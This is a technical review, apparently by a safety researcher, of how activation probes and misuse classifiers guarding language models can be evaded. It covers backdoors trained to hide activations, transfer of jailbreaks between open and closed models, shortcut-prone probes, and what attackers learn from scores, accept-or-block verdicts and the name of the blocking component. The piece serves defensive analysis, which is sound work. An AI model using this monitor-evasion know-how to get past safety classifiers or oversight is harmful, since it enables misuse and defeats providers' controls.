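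In one case, Bailey and colleagues evaded probes without targeting any detector. They attacked a version of the model trained with Circuit Breakers, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it receives a harmful request. Their attack, which aimed only to get harmful answers, succeeded 95% of the time and also evaded many of the separate monitors. They think the attack had to keep the model's built-in defence from recognising the request as harmful, which also hid the request from other detectors that relied on similar signs. The generation-based probes still detected it, although their scores moved closer to those for harmless text. If they are right about the cause, attackers who know nothing about the provider's probe could still practise evading it on a public model with this kind of training.

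### A probe trained after the attack

In the tests so far, the hidden detector existed before the attack, but Bailey and colleagues also ran an experiment in the opposite order. The attackers first fine-tuned a backdoor into the model, training it to answer harmful requests whenever the prompt included a secret trigger and to keep its activations inconspicuous when it did. The defender then trained new monitors on the altered model, without any examples of the trigger. The attackers could not have copied the monitors' weights, because those did not exist yet.

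The backdoor still evaded fresh monitors of every type the attackers had prepared for, and of some types they had not. Evasion made the backdoor only slightly less effective. The model answered 94.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 95.5% for a backdoor not designed to evade monitors. TED, an anomaly detector the attackers had not targeted, was an exception, and one version of it worked better after the attack than before. When the attackers prepared only for anomaly detectors, they also partly evaded the probes, but had much less success with generation-based ones.

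These attackers could modify the model itself, which gave them far more power than someone who sends prompts to an API. The experiment is most relevant to a provider that hosts a model somebody else trained. It also matters more widely because retraining a probe from scratch, with weights no outsider had seen, did not restore detection.

Two later studies of fine-tuned models seem to disagree about this. Gupta and Jenner found that a version of Llama 2 7B rewarded for evading one linear probe also tended to evade a newly trained probe of the same kind. Wehner and Fritz penalised a model for activations that their probes scored as toxic, or taught it to prefer answers with lower scores. Probes not used in this training, including new ones trained afterwards, still ranked toxic answers above other answers 93% to 99% of the time.

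The difference probably comes from what each study rewarded. Gupta and Jenner's model was rewarded for staying harmful while lowering its probe scores, which is what an attacker wants. Wehner and Fritz were trying to make their model less toxic and gave it no reward for hiding toxicity from the probe. They also used a small model and ran each experiment only once. Their result is reassuring about accidental evasion but is weaker evidence about deliberate evasion.

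### From embeddings to text

The transfer results above may overstate the danger to a provider, because API users cannot alter embeddings. Bailey and colleagues also developed attacks made of ordinary text, but they worked on 20 harmful requests one at a time, with grey-box access. These text attacks partly evaded every probe they targeted, though they did not fully evade the generation-based probes and got harmful answers less often than the embedding attacks did. The researchers also searched for one piece of text that would work on all requests, but did not find one. The published transfer tests used only embedding attacks, so they do not show how often text that evades a substitute probe also evades a hidden one.

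If the model is public, an attacker can test attacks on a substitute probe without limit and use its scores in place of those the provider withholds. The attacker can also read the model's raw output values on their own machine. The access that Bailey and colleagues assumed for text attacks is therefore realistic here, as long as attacks that evade the substitute also evade the hidden probe.

How well a text attack works may depend on the guarded model. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested attacks tuned against a known detector on different kinds of model. The detector still flagged all 100 attacked prompts on Falcon-Mamba, which processes text differently from most language models, but the same attack weakened the detector on a conventional model. Bailey and colleagues' harmfulness tests all used Llama-3-8B-Instruct or versions of it, so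 their results may not hold for other models.

Evasion may also make the answer worse. Bailey and colleagues had a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, write database queries while an embedding attack kept monitors from recognising that it was writing them. The attack could evade monitors on all 26 layers, but fewer of the queries worked as the number of monitored layers increased. The ICLR version of the study calls this an obfuscation tax. Hiding which layer a probe reads could increase the tax, because an attacker who doesn't know the layer has to evade probes on all the likely ones. A provider that reads every layer, as Anthropic does, gets the same effect without keeping the layer secret.

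Nobody has shown that evading a probe generally makes a model's answers to harmful requests worse. The grader in the harmfulness tests judged whether an answer was harmful and looked useful, but didn't check whether its instructions would work. If evasion introduces technical errors, the 90% success rate may overstate the danger.

### Why separately trained probes may share blind spots

Two people who train probes independently may teach them the same shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn the usual phrasing of harmful requests and words that often appear in them. They trained probes on seven openly released models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, each to separate one public set of harmful questions from one set of harmless instructions. Nearly all the probes were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the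 same two sets, but the probes caught at most 43% of harmful requests from two other public collections, and in one case none.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model's activations. On the familiar examples, it did nearly as well as the probes, with accuracy ranging from 84% to 100% and usually above 95%. High accuracy on a familiar dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harm itself.

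Wang and colleagues then tested whether the probes were responding to phrasing or to meaning. They replaced the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. When the rewrites were reworded so that they no longer sounded like the originals, probes on three models classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Alarming words also caused false positives, at a rate of 40% to 80% on safe prompts from XSTest, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a computer process.

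These patterns are in the text, so a substitute probe can learn them without the provider's examples. If both probes depend on the usual phrasing of harmful requests, a harmful request phrased differently will tend to score lower on both. Wang and colleagues also found the weakness in probes that read the first, middle or last layer, and in both linear classifiers and small neural networks, so hiding those design choices would not protect a probe that had learned the shortcut.

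The evidence that different probes miss the same requests is still indirect. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on one set of harmful questions caught 29% of the requests in the HarmBench collection, and a probe trained on another set caught 7.5%. Both must have missed at least 63.5% of the collection, but two probes this weak would miss about 66% in common even if their errors were independent, so the overlap doesn't show that one probe's mistakes predict the other's. The sharp drop in detection on new collections also suggests that each probe had learned some quirks of its own dataset. Those quirks would differ between a provider's probe and an attacker's substitute, so a request that evades the substitute would be less likely to evade the provider's probe.

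When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of each collection correctly. The probes had not learned to use this information, which was available in the models. A language model in the second stage of a cascade may therefore catch harmful requests that a probe misjudges by relying on shortcuts, provided that the probe passes them on.

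### What different training data changes

Better training data can remove some of these shortcuts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes designed to detect malicious instructions planted in the material an AI agent reads. In the standard test, the probes ranked attacks above harmless conversations about 99% of the time. This fell to 87% when each attack was compared with a matching conversation without the attack, because the probes had partly learned to recognise the kinds of conversation in which attacks appeared. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data raised the 87% to 98%. These figures are medians over six models, for applications included in the training data.

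Careful data also made a difference in Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments. During training, they put both harmful and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the probe could not simply learn to flag the templates. They tested it on harmful and harmless prompts with matching sentence structure and length. The probe ranked these correctly 99% of the time, while a classifier that used only surface features did so 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Like Wang and colleagues' probes, it did worse on unfamiliar material. When they left the hardest category of prompts out of training, the probe ranked prompts in that category correctly 78% of the time.

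Probes may respond to the appearance of harm even when their training data includes misleading vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The probes clearly beat a text-only classifier there. On a different set of prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and on some models their advantage over the text classifier almost disappeared. Tsatsos concludes that the probes detect the appearance of harm as well as harm itself.

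A provider therefore gains more from hiding its training data than from hiding the layer or the type of probe. If the provider trains on matched pairs and the attacker trains a substitute probe on ordinary public datasets, the substitute will probably depend more on phrasing. Rewording that lowers the substitute's score may then not lower the score of the provider's probe. The provider loses this advantage if the attacker also trains on matched pairs, which are fairly easy to produce with language models and published methods.

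Two detectors trained on different data can differ greatly. The truthfulness probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary true and false statements performed close to chance at recognising lies a model told to please its user. Some probes ranked examples from another domain the wrong way round more often than not, as a negative $r_\Sigma$ would produce. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains worked well on every one. An attacker who doesn't know which harms a provider's data covers could likewise train a substitute probe on a broad mixture, or try to evade many different substitutes at once.

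In Bailey and colleagues' backdoor experiment, the training and validation data differed only slightly, but a model that evaded a probe trained on the training data could still fail to evade one trained on the validation data. They overcame this by preparing against 48 probes, all trained on the training data but made to differ from one another. Their attackers could change the model's weights. An attacker who can only write text might need more substitute probes, or might find no text that evades them all.

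## Whether evasion carries over when the model is hidden too

People who use Claude or Gemini cannot download the guarded model or its probe. An attacker must therefore practise on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with a substitute probe trained on that model's activations. They can then send the prompts that evaded the substitute to the provider's API and hope that they evade the real probe too.

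Two things have to carry over together. The hidden model must give a harmful answer, and the hidden probe must score the exchange below its threshold:

$$P(\text{evasion}) = P(\text{harmful answer}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{harmful answer})$$

The last term is the share of harmful answers that the probe fails to flag. Research on transfer between language models often measures only the chance of a harmful answer. For example, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a transfer as successful if an attack made for one model also gets a harmful answer from another.

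A provider can't estimate evasion by multiplying such a figure by a probe's miss rate from a separate test. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks get harmful answers and the probe misses 20 of the 100. If the two outcomes were independent, about four attacks would get harmful answers without being flagged, but the real number could be anywhere from zero to 20. It would be close to 20 if the wording that stops the model from recognising harm also stops the probe from detecting it, as Bailey and colleagues suspected in their tests on Circuit Breakers. It would be close to zero if the model refused most of the unflagged requests, which is plausible for a probe that reads answers because a refusal contains little to flag.

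### Why different models may represent harm alike

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. According to the "platonic representation hypothesis", even models trained on different data and for different purposes converge on similar internal representations of the world. If so, when one model represents a request as harmless, another may too.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether the same jailbreaks work on similar models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. To compare two models, they passed 10,000 harmless instructions through both and, within each model, listed the 100 instructions whose activations were closest to those of each instruction. The more the two models' lists overlapped, the more similar they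 considered the models. A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on a very similar model fairly well, and sometimes predicted its success on a dissimilar one.

They also made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. When Qwen-2.5 14B imitated Gemma-2 27B, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42, and strong jailbreaks on Qwen became more likely to work on Gemma. This suggests that a hidden model's ordinary answers can reveal something about how it represents text. But the targets were all open-weight models, and none had a probe. The results make it plausible that a jailbreak that gets harmful answers from one model will get them from another, but they don't show whether it would also keep probe scores low on both.

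Angell and colleagues think jailbreaks exploit flaws in the model's representations, and they recommend classifiers separate from the model. A probe is only partly separate, because it reads the activations that may contain those flaws.

### Why an attacker can't copy a probe from one model to another

Two models may represent harm similarly but encode it in different activation values. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe for one of its layers needs 8,192 weights. That probe can't be applied directly to a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

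Activations of equal length don't solve the problem. Imagine two models with activations of two numbers each, identical except that one stores the numbers in reverse order. A text that produces (3, 1) in the first model produces (1, 3) in the second. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives 3 on the first model but 1 on the second, where it would need weights (0, 1) to give the same score. More generally, if a rotation or reflection $R$ turns one model's activations $h$ into the other's, then

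$$w \cdot h = (Rw) \cdot (Rh)$$

and the second model needs a probe with weights $Rw$. Rotating or reflecting the activations leaves all the distances between them unchanged. The two models would therefore have identical lists of neighbours and count as perfectly similar, while a probe copied from one to the other could be useless.

To work out $R$, an attacker would need activations from both models for the same texts, but the provider's API doesn't return activations. Real models also differ in more complicated ways than a rotation. The attacker therefore has to rely on text, which both models accept as input.

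The cosine similarity between two probes' weights is meaningless when the probes read different models. One can still compare their scores on the same texts, but as with two probes on one model, probes that agree on ordinary text may disagree on text built to fool one of them.

### Attacks developed on Mistral and used against Qwen

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* includes a test close to the usual commercial case. The researchers developed attacks to get harmful answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct without triggering a detector that read its activations. They then sent the same attacks unchanged to Qwen2.5-7B, which also had a detector reading its activations. At a 1% false positive rate, between 0.24% and 13.2% of attempts got a harmful answer from Qwen without being flagged, depending on the type of attack.

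These figures are shares of all the attacks sent to Qwen, including those that got no harmful answer. The same paper's figures for attacks developed on Qwen itself are shares of harmful answers only, so the two sets are not directly comparable. The researchers also sent the Mistral attacks to an unmonitored Qwen, which allows a rough conversion.

| Type of attack | Harmful answer from unmonitored Qwen | Harmful answer and no flag from monitored Qwen | Approximate share of harmful answers missed |
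|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken (ready-made templates) | 19.3% | 4.6% | 24% |
| DeepInception (fictional framing) | 11.6% | 0.24% | 2% |
| Multilingual (translation) | 24.2% | 13.2% | 55% |
| AutoDAN (automated search) | 31.7% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. It is approximate because the monitored Qwen had extra training and may have given fewer harmful answers than the unmonitored one. If it did, the detector missed a larger share than the table shows.

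AutoDAN got harmful answers from Qwen more often than any other type of attack, but the detector missed only about 1.6% of them. When the researchers developed AutoDAN attacks on Qwen itself, against a detector with a different secret key, the hidden detector missed 37% of harmful answers. Comparing that 37% with 1.6% is fairer than using the raw 0.5%, which would make the gap look three times as large.

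The translated attacks did not lose effectiveness in the same way. The detector missed about 55% of the harmful answers they produced, compared with 34% for translated attacks that were selected on Qwen without regard to any detector. A translation isn't fitted closely to one model, so changing the model may weaken it less. Hiding the model is likely to help most against attacks that depend on fine details of the model the attacker practiced on.

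The detectors in this test used activation watermarking, which trains a model to mark its harmful answers with a randomly drawn secret. The Mistral and Qwen detectors had different secrets, so the test changed both the model and the secret, and the low figures may be due as much to the new secret as to the new model. The secret clearly matters, since on Qwen alone, AutoDAN attacks aimed at one ordinary probe got 93% of their harmful answers past a separately trained one. The Mistral-to-Qwen results don't include an ordinary probe, so they can't show how much of that 93% would remain if the model also changed.

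### A direct test with ordinary probes

Gupta and Jenner tested ordinary linear probes across models. They rewarded versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B for giving harmful answers that scored low on each model's own probe. They fed these answers to Qwen 2.5 14B as if Qwen had written them, and measured how many Qwen's probes caught. The Llama 2 answers noticeably reduced recall at Qwen's early layers but hardly affected it at the middle and late layers. The Llama 3 answers had little or no effect at any layer.

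Changes inside the Llama models, which a different model would not share, can explain at most part of why the evasion failed to carry over to most of Qwen's layers. In a separate analysis of Llama 2, Gupta and Jenner attributed about 70% of the fall in recall to changes in what the model wrote. Scores were also lower when the original model processed the same answers. Much of the evasion was therefore in the text rather than in the model's internal changes.

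The Llama 3 result is weaker evidence because there may have been little evasion to carry over. In a similar run aimed at the same layer, Llama 3 8B evaded its own probe only 31% of the time.

This experiment is encouraging for providers with hidden models, but Gupta and Jenner supplied the answers as well as the prompts. An API user can write only the prompt, and the hidden model answers in its own words, if it answers at all. The experiment therefore tested whether low scores carried over, but not whether the hidden model would give harmful answers. It also used answers that were each developed on a single model. Attacks that worked on several open-weight models and their probes might carry over better.

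### Attacks that were not aimed at a probe

Google's experiments used a closed model and ordinary probes, but the jailbreaks were not designed to evade a probe. Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful cybersecurity prompts. The probe they selected for further study missed 2.4% of the jailbroken prompts, while a linear probe that averaged its scores over the prompt missed 70%.

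Most of that difference comes from how the probes combine tokens. Before the jailbreaks, the selected probe missed 8.6% of the prompts and the averaging probe missed 14%. The jailbreaks made the prompts easier for the selected probe to catch, perhaps because their wording is itself suspicious. For the averaging probe, the extra text probably diluted the signs of harm. Google also tried a linear probe trained in the same way that used the highest value of a running average instead. It missed only 3% of the jailbreaks, with the same false positive rate of about 1% on short, ordinary prompts. (On very long harmless prompts, its false positive rate was 14%, compared with 0.5% for plain averaging.)

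The 70% is therefore weak evidence that evasion carries over between models. It mainly reveals a design fault that an attacker could exploit without knowing that a probe existed, so secrecy gives no protection against it. The 2.4% is the share of prompts that the probe failed to flag, whether or not Gemini would have given a harmful answer, so it isn't an evasion rate either.

Kramár and colleagues did check for harmful answers in another test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful prompt. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten prompts. Giving the rewriting model feedback over several attempts was not significantly better than a single attempt. This result should worry providers of closed models more than the public jailbreaks do, because rewriting a prompt requires neither access to the guarded model's weights nor a substitute probe. Unlike this probe, one that also read the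 answer would have another chance to detect the harm.

Probes vary widely in how well they catch jailbreaks that were not designed to evade a detector. In the activation-watermarking experiments, an ordinary probe on Qwen missed between 33% and 86% of the harmful answers produced by four types of such jailbreak. Bailey and colleagues' probes caught most of the published jailbreaks they were tested on. These tests help estimate how much ordinary misuse a probe will catch, but they are weaker tests of secrecy, because an attacker who practises against a substitute probe may evade the real one more often.

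More distant evidence comes from *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, May 2026). Shah and colleagues trained small language models to write attacks against particular open-weight models, and these attackers succeeded nearly every time against models without the defences under study. In arguing for releasing the attack tools, Shah and colleagues remark that the attackers did not seem to transfer trivially to other frontier models. They give no figures, and the remark leaves open whether a little more work would make the attacks transfer. The attackers were trying to overcome the models' own resistance to jailbreaks and planted instructions and had no probe to evade, so the remark is evidence about whether harmful answers carry over, but not about whether low probe scores do.

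### Closed models, fine-tuned models and public models

The value of hiding a probe's weights depends on how much an attacker knows about the model it monitors. With a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, hiding the model probably provides most of the protection, because the probe's weights are of little use without the model's activations. Keeping the probe's weights secret as well mainly helps if the model's weights leak, since an attacker would still have to train a substitute probe.

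The tests on Qwen suggest that attacks fitted to another model's detector lose much of their effect on a closed model. But these tests used models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies sell. Angell and colleagues found a closer link between model similarity and jailbreak transfer among models with at least 14 billion parameters than among all the models they studied.

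Some providers fine-tune a public model on their own data and keep the resulting weights private. An attacker who knows or guesses the starting model is in a better position than one facing a closed model. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of layers and the length of the activations unchanged, and because it starts from the public weights, the two models are likely to store information in much the same way. A substitute probe trained on the public model may therefore give roughly correct scores on the private version.

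The evidence on jailbreaks fits this expectation. *One Leak Away* (2025) tested jailbreaks developed on several public models against five fine-tuned versions of each. Jailbreaks developed on a model's own public base consistently transferred better than those developed on unrelated models. The researchers suspect this is because fine-tuned models keep features learned in their original training. They measured only whether the jailbreaks worked, so the risk to a probe is inferred from the similarity of the models' activations.

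A provider that serves a public model unchanged can't rely on hiding the model, because companies that host public models usually advertise them by name, so an attacker knows which one to download. Only the probe is then hidden, and this can give little protection when the attacker trains a similar probe, as the 93% miss rate on Qwen shows. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* acknowledges that providers with private weights may already benefit from attackers' uncertainty, and recommends its secret keys particularly for models that outsiders can obtain or closely approximate.

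## What attackers learn from scores and from accept-or-block answers

People who attack Claude or Gemini can send attempts to the provider's own API and adjust them based on the responses. They don't need attacks developed on another model to transfer, because every attempt is tested against the real model and the real probe. The difficulty is the number of attempts needed, which depends on how much the API reveals about each one. Returning the probe's score would make the search much quicker than returning only an answer or a block. Even so, testers have beaten safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI using only accept-or-block answers.

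### What an API can reveal

An attacker who sees scores can find out with two queries which of two blocked wordings came closer to passing. The two wordings look the same to an attacker who sees only accept-or-block answers, and repeating the queries does not help if the detector always gives the same text the same score.

Providers have little reason to return a misuse score with a model's answer, but scores and verdicts can leak in other ways. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study of safeguards made of several components, notes that some companies offer a moderation API that customers can query separately from the model. If the API uses the same classifier as the model's safeguards, or a closely related one, an attacker can test that classifier on its own. A probe is harder to expose by accident, because it cannot score a text until the model it guards has processed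 it.

An API may also reveal which component blocked a request. A typical system has a classifier on the prompt, the guarded model's training to refuse, and a classifier on the answer. An attacker who sees "Blocked by the output classifier" learns that the attempt got past the other two.

Attackers can also learn from where an answer stops. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe classifiers that check an answer in batches of tokens while the model is writing it. If the system streams the answer, the user can see how far it got before the block. An attempt that lasts for 300 tokens may have come closer to success than one that lasts for 50, so the stopping point could act as a rough score, although the harmful part may just have come later. None of the attacks described below used this signal. McKenzie and colleagues warn separately that, with streaming, each blocked attempt may still release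 the opening of a harmful answer, and an attacker could collect those openings over many queries.

Information theory lets us compare these kinds of feedback by measuring their information in bits. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Feedback with $k$ equally likely outcomes carries $\log_2 k$ bits, or less if some outcomes are more likely than others.

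| Feedback | Possible outcomes | Most information per query |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| Name of the blocking component, out of three | 4, including success | 2 bits |
| Stopping point, with eight checks per answer | 9, including a finished answer | 3.2 bits |
| Score rounded to two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 bits |

These maximum values overstate how informative the verdict usually is, because the two possible verdicts are far from equally likely when an attacker starts work on a strong detector.

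### Why blind search is slow

If the detector flags a share $p$ of an attacker's attempts, the average information in one verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An accept-or-block verdict gives the attacker 1 bit of information on average when the detector blocks half of all attempts. When it blocks 99.9% of them, the average falls to about 0.011 bits, so an attacker needs about 88 verdicts to collect one bit. Each block provides almost no information because the attacker expected it. An attempt that gets through provides about 10 bits, but that happens only once in a thousand attempts.

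An attacker who has found something that sometimes works faces a different problem, which is telling whether a change has improved it. For example, they may have two variants of an attack, one that the detector flags 52% of the time and another that it flags 50% of the time. They don't know these rates and have to estimate them by trying each variant on many different requests. The standard formula for the number of queries per variant is

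$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 keeps the chance of seeing a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real one. With $p_1 = 0.52$ and $p_2 = 0.50$,

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{0.2496 + 0.25}{0.0004} \approx 9{,}800$$

The attacker therefore needs roughly 10,000 queries for each variant, or 20,000 for one comparison. Larger improvements take far fewer queries to detect. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 per variant, and telling 50% from 90% takes about 17.

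How much would scores help? Suppose that scores before the sigmoid follow a bell curve across requests, and that a change to the attack lowers every score by one twentieth of a standard deviation. If the detector was flagging half of all attempts, it now flags 48%. An attacker who sees scores can compare the two averages, which takes

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 6{,}300$$

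queries per variant, wherever the threshold lies. An attacker who sees only verdicts needs more, and the number depends on how many attempts the detector is already flagging.

| Share of attempts flagged | Information in one verdict | Average attempts per success | Queries per variant with verdicts | Queries per variant with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 2 | 9,900 | 6,300 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 10 | 18,000 | 6,300 |
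| 99% | 0.081 bits | 100 | 83,000 | 6,300 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 1,000 | 516,000 | 6,300 |

An attacker who can't see the scores needs about 80 times as many queries to make the comparison when the detector flags 99.9% of attempts, but only about 1.6 times as many when it flags half. Hiding the scores therefore helps most against attackers who have made no progress, and much less against those who have an attack that works half the time.

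The last two columns assume a simple comparison, with new requests for every query. Better-designed tests need fewer queries with either kind of feedback. With scores the reduction can be very large, as with the two blocked wordings, where two queries were enough. The table shows why blind search is slow, but its figures are not the minimum number of queries a skilled attacker would need.

### Image classifiers and the cost of losing the scores

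Attackers can fool an image classifier without seeing its scores. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Brendel, Rauber and Bethge used only the final labels that classifiers returned to make them mislabel images that looked almost unchanged to a person. Their method worked on standard research models and on two commercial systems from Clarifai.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many more queries an attacker needs when a classifier hides its scores. They tried to make a classifier give an image a particular wrong label. When the classifier returned a probability for every label, they succeeded 99% of the time, with a median of about 12,000 queries per image. When it returned only the top label, they still succeeded 90% of the time, but the median rose to about 2.7 million queries, more than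 200 times as many.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2020) needed far fewer queries than earlier attacks that used only labels. If a provider measures how many queries today's best attack needs when it sees only accept-or-block answers, it should expect later attacks to need fewer.

Images are easier to attack than text. An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but can change text only by swapping, adding or removing whole tokens. An altered image also only has to look the same to a person, while an altered request must still get a useful answer from the guarded model. For some years it was therefore unclear whether accept-or-block answers alone would be enough for an attacker to get past the classifiers that protect language models.

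### Language models that learn from verdicts

An attacker, whether a person or a language model, starts with a good deal of knowledge about how classifiers fail and can try large changes instead of small ones. The calculations above suggest that a few dozen accept-or-block answers could then be useful.

In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) tested this on a probe that used Llama-3.3-70B's activations to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm or large benefits. On datasets unlike its training data, the probe ranked high-stakes conversations above ordinary ones 91% of the time.

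In each run, an attacking language model had 20 rounds, with five conversations per round, to write high-stakes conversations that the probe would miss. A second language model judged whether each conversation really was high-stakes. The attacker was then told whether each attempt had succeeded, with a brief reason from the judge. As Blandfort and Graham describe it, this feedback did not include the probe's scores, which they recorded for their own analysis. The experiment therefore tests what an attacker can do with verdicts and the judge's brief explanations.

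| Attacking model | Probe's miss rate in the first round | Probe's miss rate in the second half of the run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12% | 42% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4% | 3.7% |

GPT-5 clearly learned from the feedback in at most 100 attempts per run, but the size of the improvement is less certain. The 8% miss rate in the first round would be two misses out of 25 conversations (five runs of five), which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. Results also varied widely between runs. The probe missed 78% of Gemma's conversations in one run and none in two others.

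GPT-5 also had an easier task than someone trying to misuse a model. It could choose any high-stakes subject and drop those the probe recognised, whereas a person who wants help with a particular weapon cannot switch to another subject. It also wrote both sides of the conversation, so it never had to get an answer from a guarded model.

A further test used a probe on the smaller model Qwen3-8B. The probe missed 85% of GPT-5's high-stakes conversations when their subject was unrestricted, but 40% when they had to involve someone trying to do something illegal or ethically questionable. Of the five subjects Blandfort and Graham tried, this was the closest to misuse and the hardest for GPT-5. Each result for a restricted subject comes from a single run.

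### Google's test of repeated attempts

Kramár and colleagues at Google had an attacking language model rewrite each of 100 harmful cybersecurity prompts up to ten times. An attempt succeeded only if it evaded the monitor and drew a harmful answer from the guarded model. After each attempt, the attacking model was told whether it had met each condition. The researchers ran the procedure 20 times for each prompt.

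They compared it with an attacker who ignores the feedback and simply makes a fresh first attempt each time. If $M$ of the 20 first attempts at a prompt succeeded, the chance of at least one success in $T$ fresh attempts is

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{20}\right)^T$$

For a prompt where four of the 20 first attempts succeeded, ten fresh attempts would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Averaged over the 100 prompts, the attacker with feedback did worse than fresh attempts would, whatever the number of attempts. Showing it successful and failed attempts from other runs gave it a negligible advantage over fresh attempts. Better instructions helped more, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

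Google therefore dropped the feedback and used single rewrites for its main evaluation. In that evaluation, its selected probe missed 42% of prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google instructed to act as a classifier, missed 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. Another probe missed only 4%, but it also flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts, so no provider could use it at that threshold.

Feedback helped GPT-5 in one study but not the attacker in the other, probably partly because GPT-5 was free to change the subject and so could drop whatever the probe detects. The attacking model matters too, since GPT-OSS-120B also learned nothing from feedback in Blandfort and Graham's test. They also noticed that attackers often settled on one strategy in the first three rounds and then kept to it. Such an attacker may do worse when it sees a record of its failures than when it starts afresh each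 time. More capable models may not settle on a strategy so early, and companies have released stronger models since these experiments, so Google's result is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with feedback now.

Hiding the verdict would not have stopped Google's attacker from making fresh attempts. The attacker would still have known when an attempt succeeded, because it would have received the harmful answer. The risk from this kind of attack depends on the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the number of attempts the provider allows.

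### Knowing which component blocked the request

Knowing which component blocked an attempt helps an attacker much more than the one extra bit in the table of feedback suggests. Suppose a system has three components, and each lets through one attempt in a hundred, independently of the others, so that only one in a million gets past all three. An attacker who sees only the final verdict needs an average of a million attempts to see any sign of progress. An attacker who also sees the component's name gets a first sign after about a hundred, when the second component blocks an attempt instead of the first. They can then keep whatever worked and work on getting past the next component.

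McKenzie and colleagues tested attacks on Qwen3-14B protected by two text classifiers, one reading the prompt and the other reading the finished answer. This system refused 15% of harmless requests, more than most providers could accept. The attacks used requests from ClearHarm, a collection chosen so that any real answer would be dangerous. The best existing attack had a success rate of zero.

McKenzie and colleagues tested an attack that used feedback on which component had blocked each attempt, and it succeeded on 71% of the requests. They then removed all such feedback and instead transferred an attack developed on a similar system of their own, which succeeded on 33%. In both cases, a request counted as a success if any of 40 rewordings worked.

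The drop from 71% to 33% can't be attributed to the component's name alone, because the two attackers also developed their attacks on different systems. The attacker with the higher success rate queried the target during development, while the other had full access to a substitute system and did not use the target for development. Testing a third attacker, who could query the target but saw only whether a request got through, would have separated the effect of the name from the effect of the queries. The 71% is also the best result from four completed attacks. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the best transferred attacks by testing them on individual components of the target, which an outsider could not do, though they argue that testing on the whole system would also have worked.

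The transferred attack took 15 hours of GPU time to develop, compared with 507 for the other attack, and needed to send the target only the 40 rewordings. But McKenzie and colleagues expect it to fail against a classifier that checks an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's probe does.

When McKenzie and colleagues wrote their paper, commercial systems revealed which component had blocked a query. The API for Claude Opus 4 identified the component, and outsiders could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing the system's behaviour over several queries. McKenzie and colleagues found vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking their components separately. They recommend making every refusal look the same, for instance by having the guarded model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision.

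The value of that advice depends on how often the guarded model refuses on its own. Suppose the classifier flags half of an attacker's attempts, and the model refuses 30% of the rest. If the two kinds of refusal look alike, each response carries about 0.49 bits about the classifier's verdict instead of 1. If the attacker can already reliably get around the model's own refusals, and the model refuses only 5% of the rest, each response carries about 0.86 bits, so identical refusals slow down a beginner more than an expert.

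Response times can also reveal which component blocked a request, because a request that the first component stops never reaches the later ones. To prevent this, McKenzie and colleagues suggest sending every request through every component. In a cascade that begins with a probe, this would defeat the probe's purpose, which is to keep most requests from reaching a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so sending it all would run that classifier about 18 times as often.

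Anthropic's API for Claude Fable 5 returns a reason and a category with each block, which still shows that a classifier, not the model, made the decision.

### Verdicts alone against Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers

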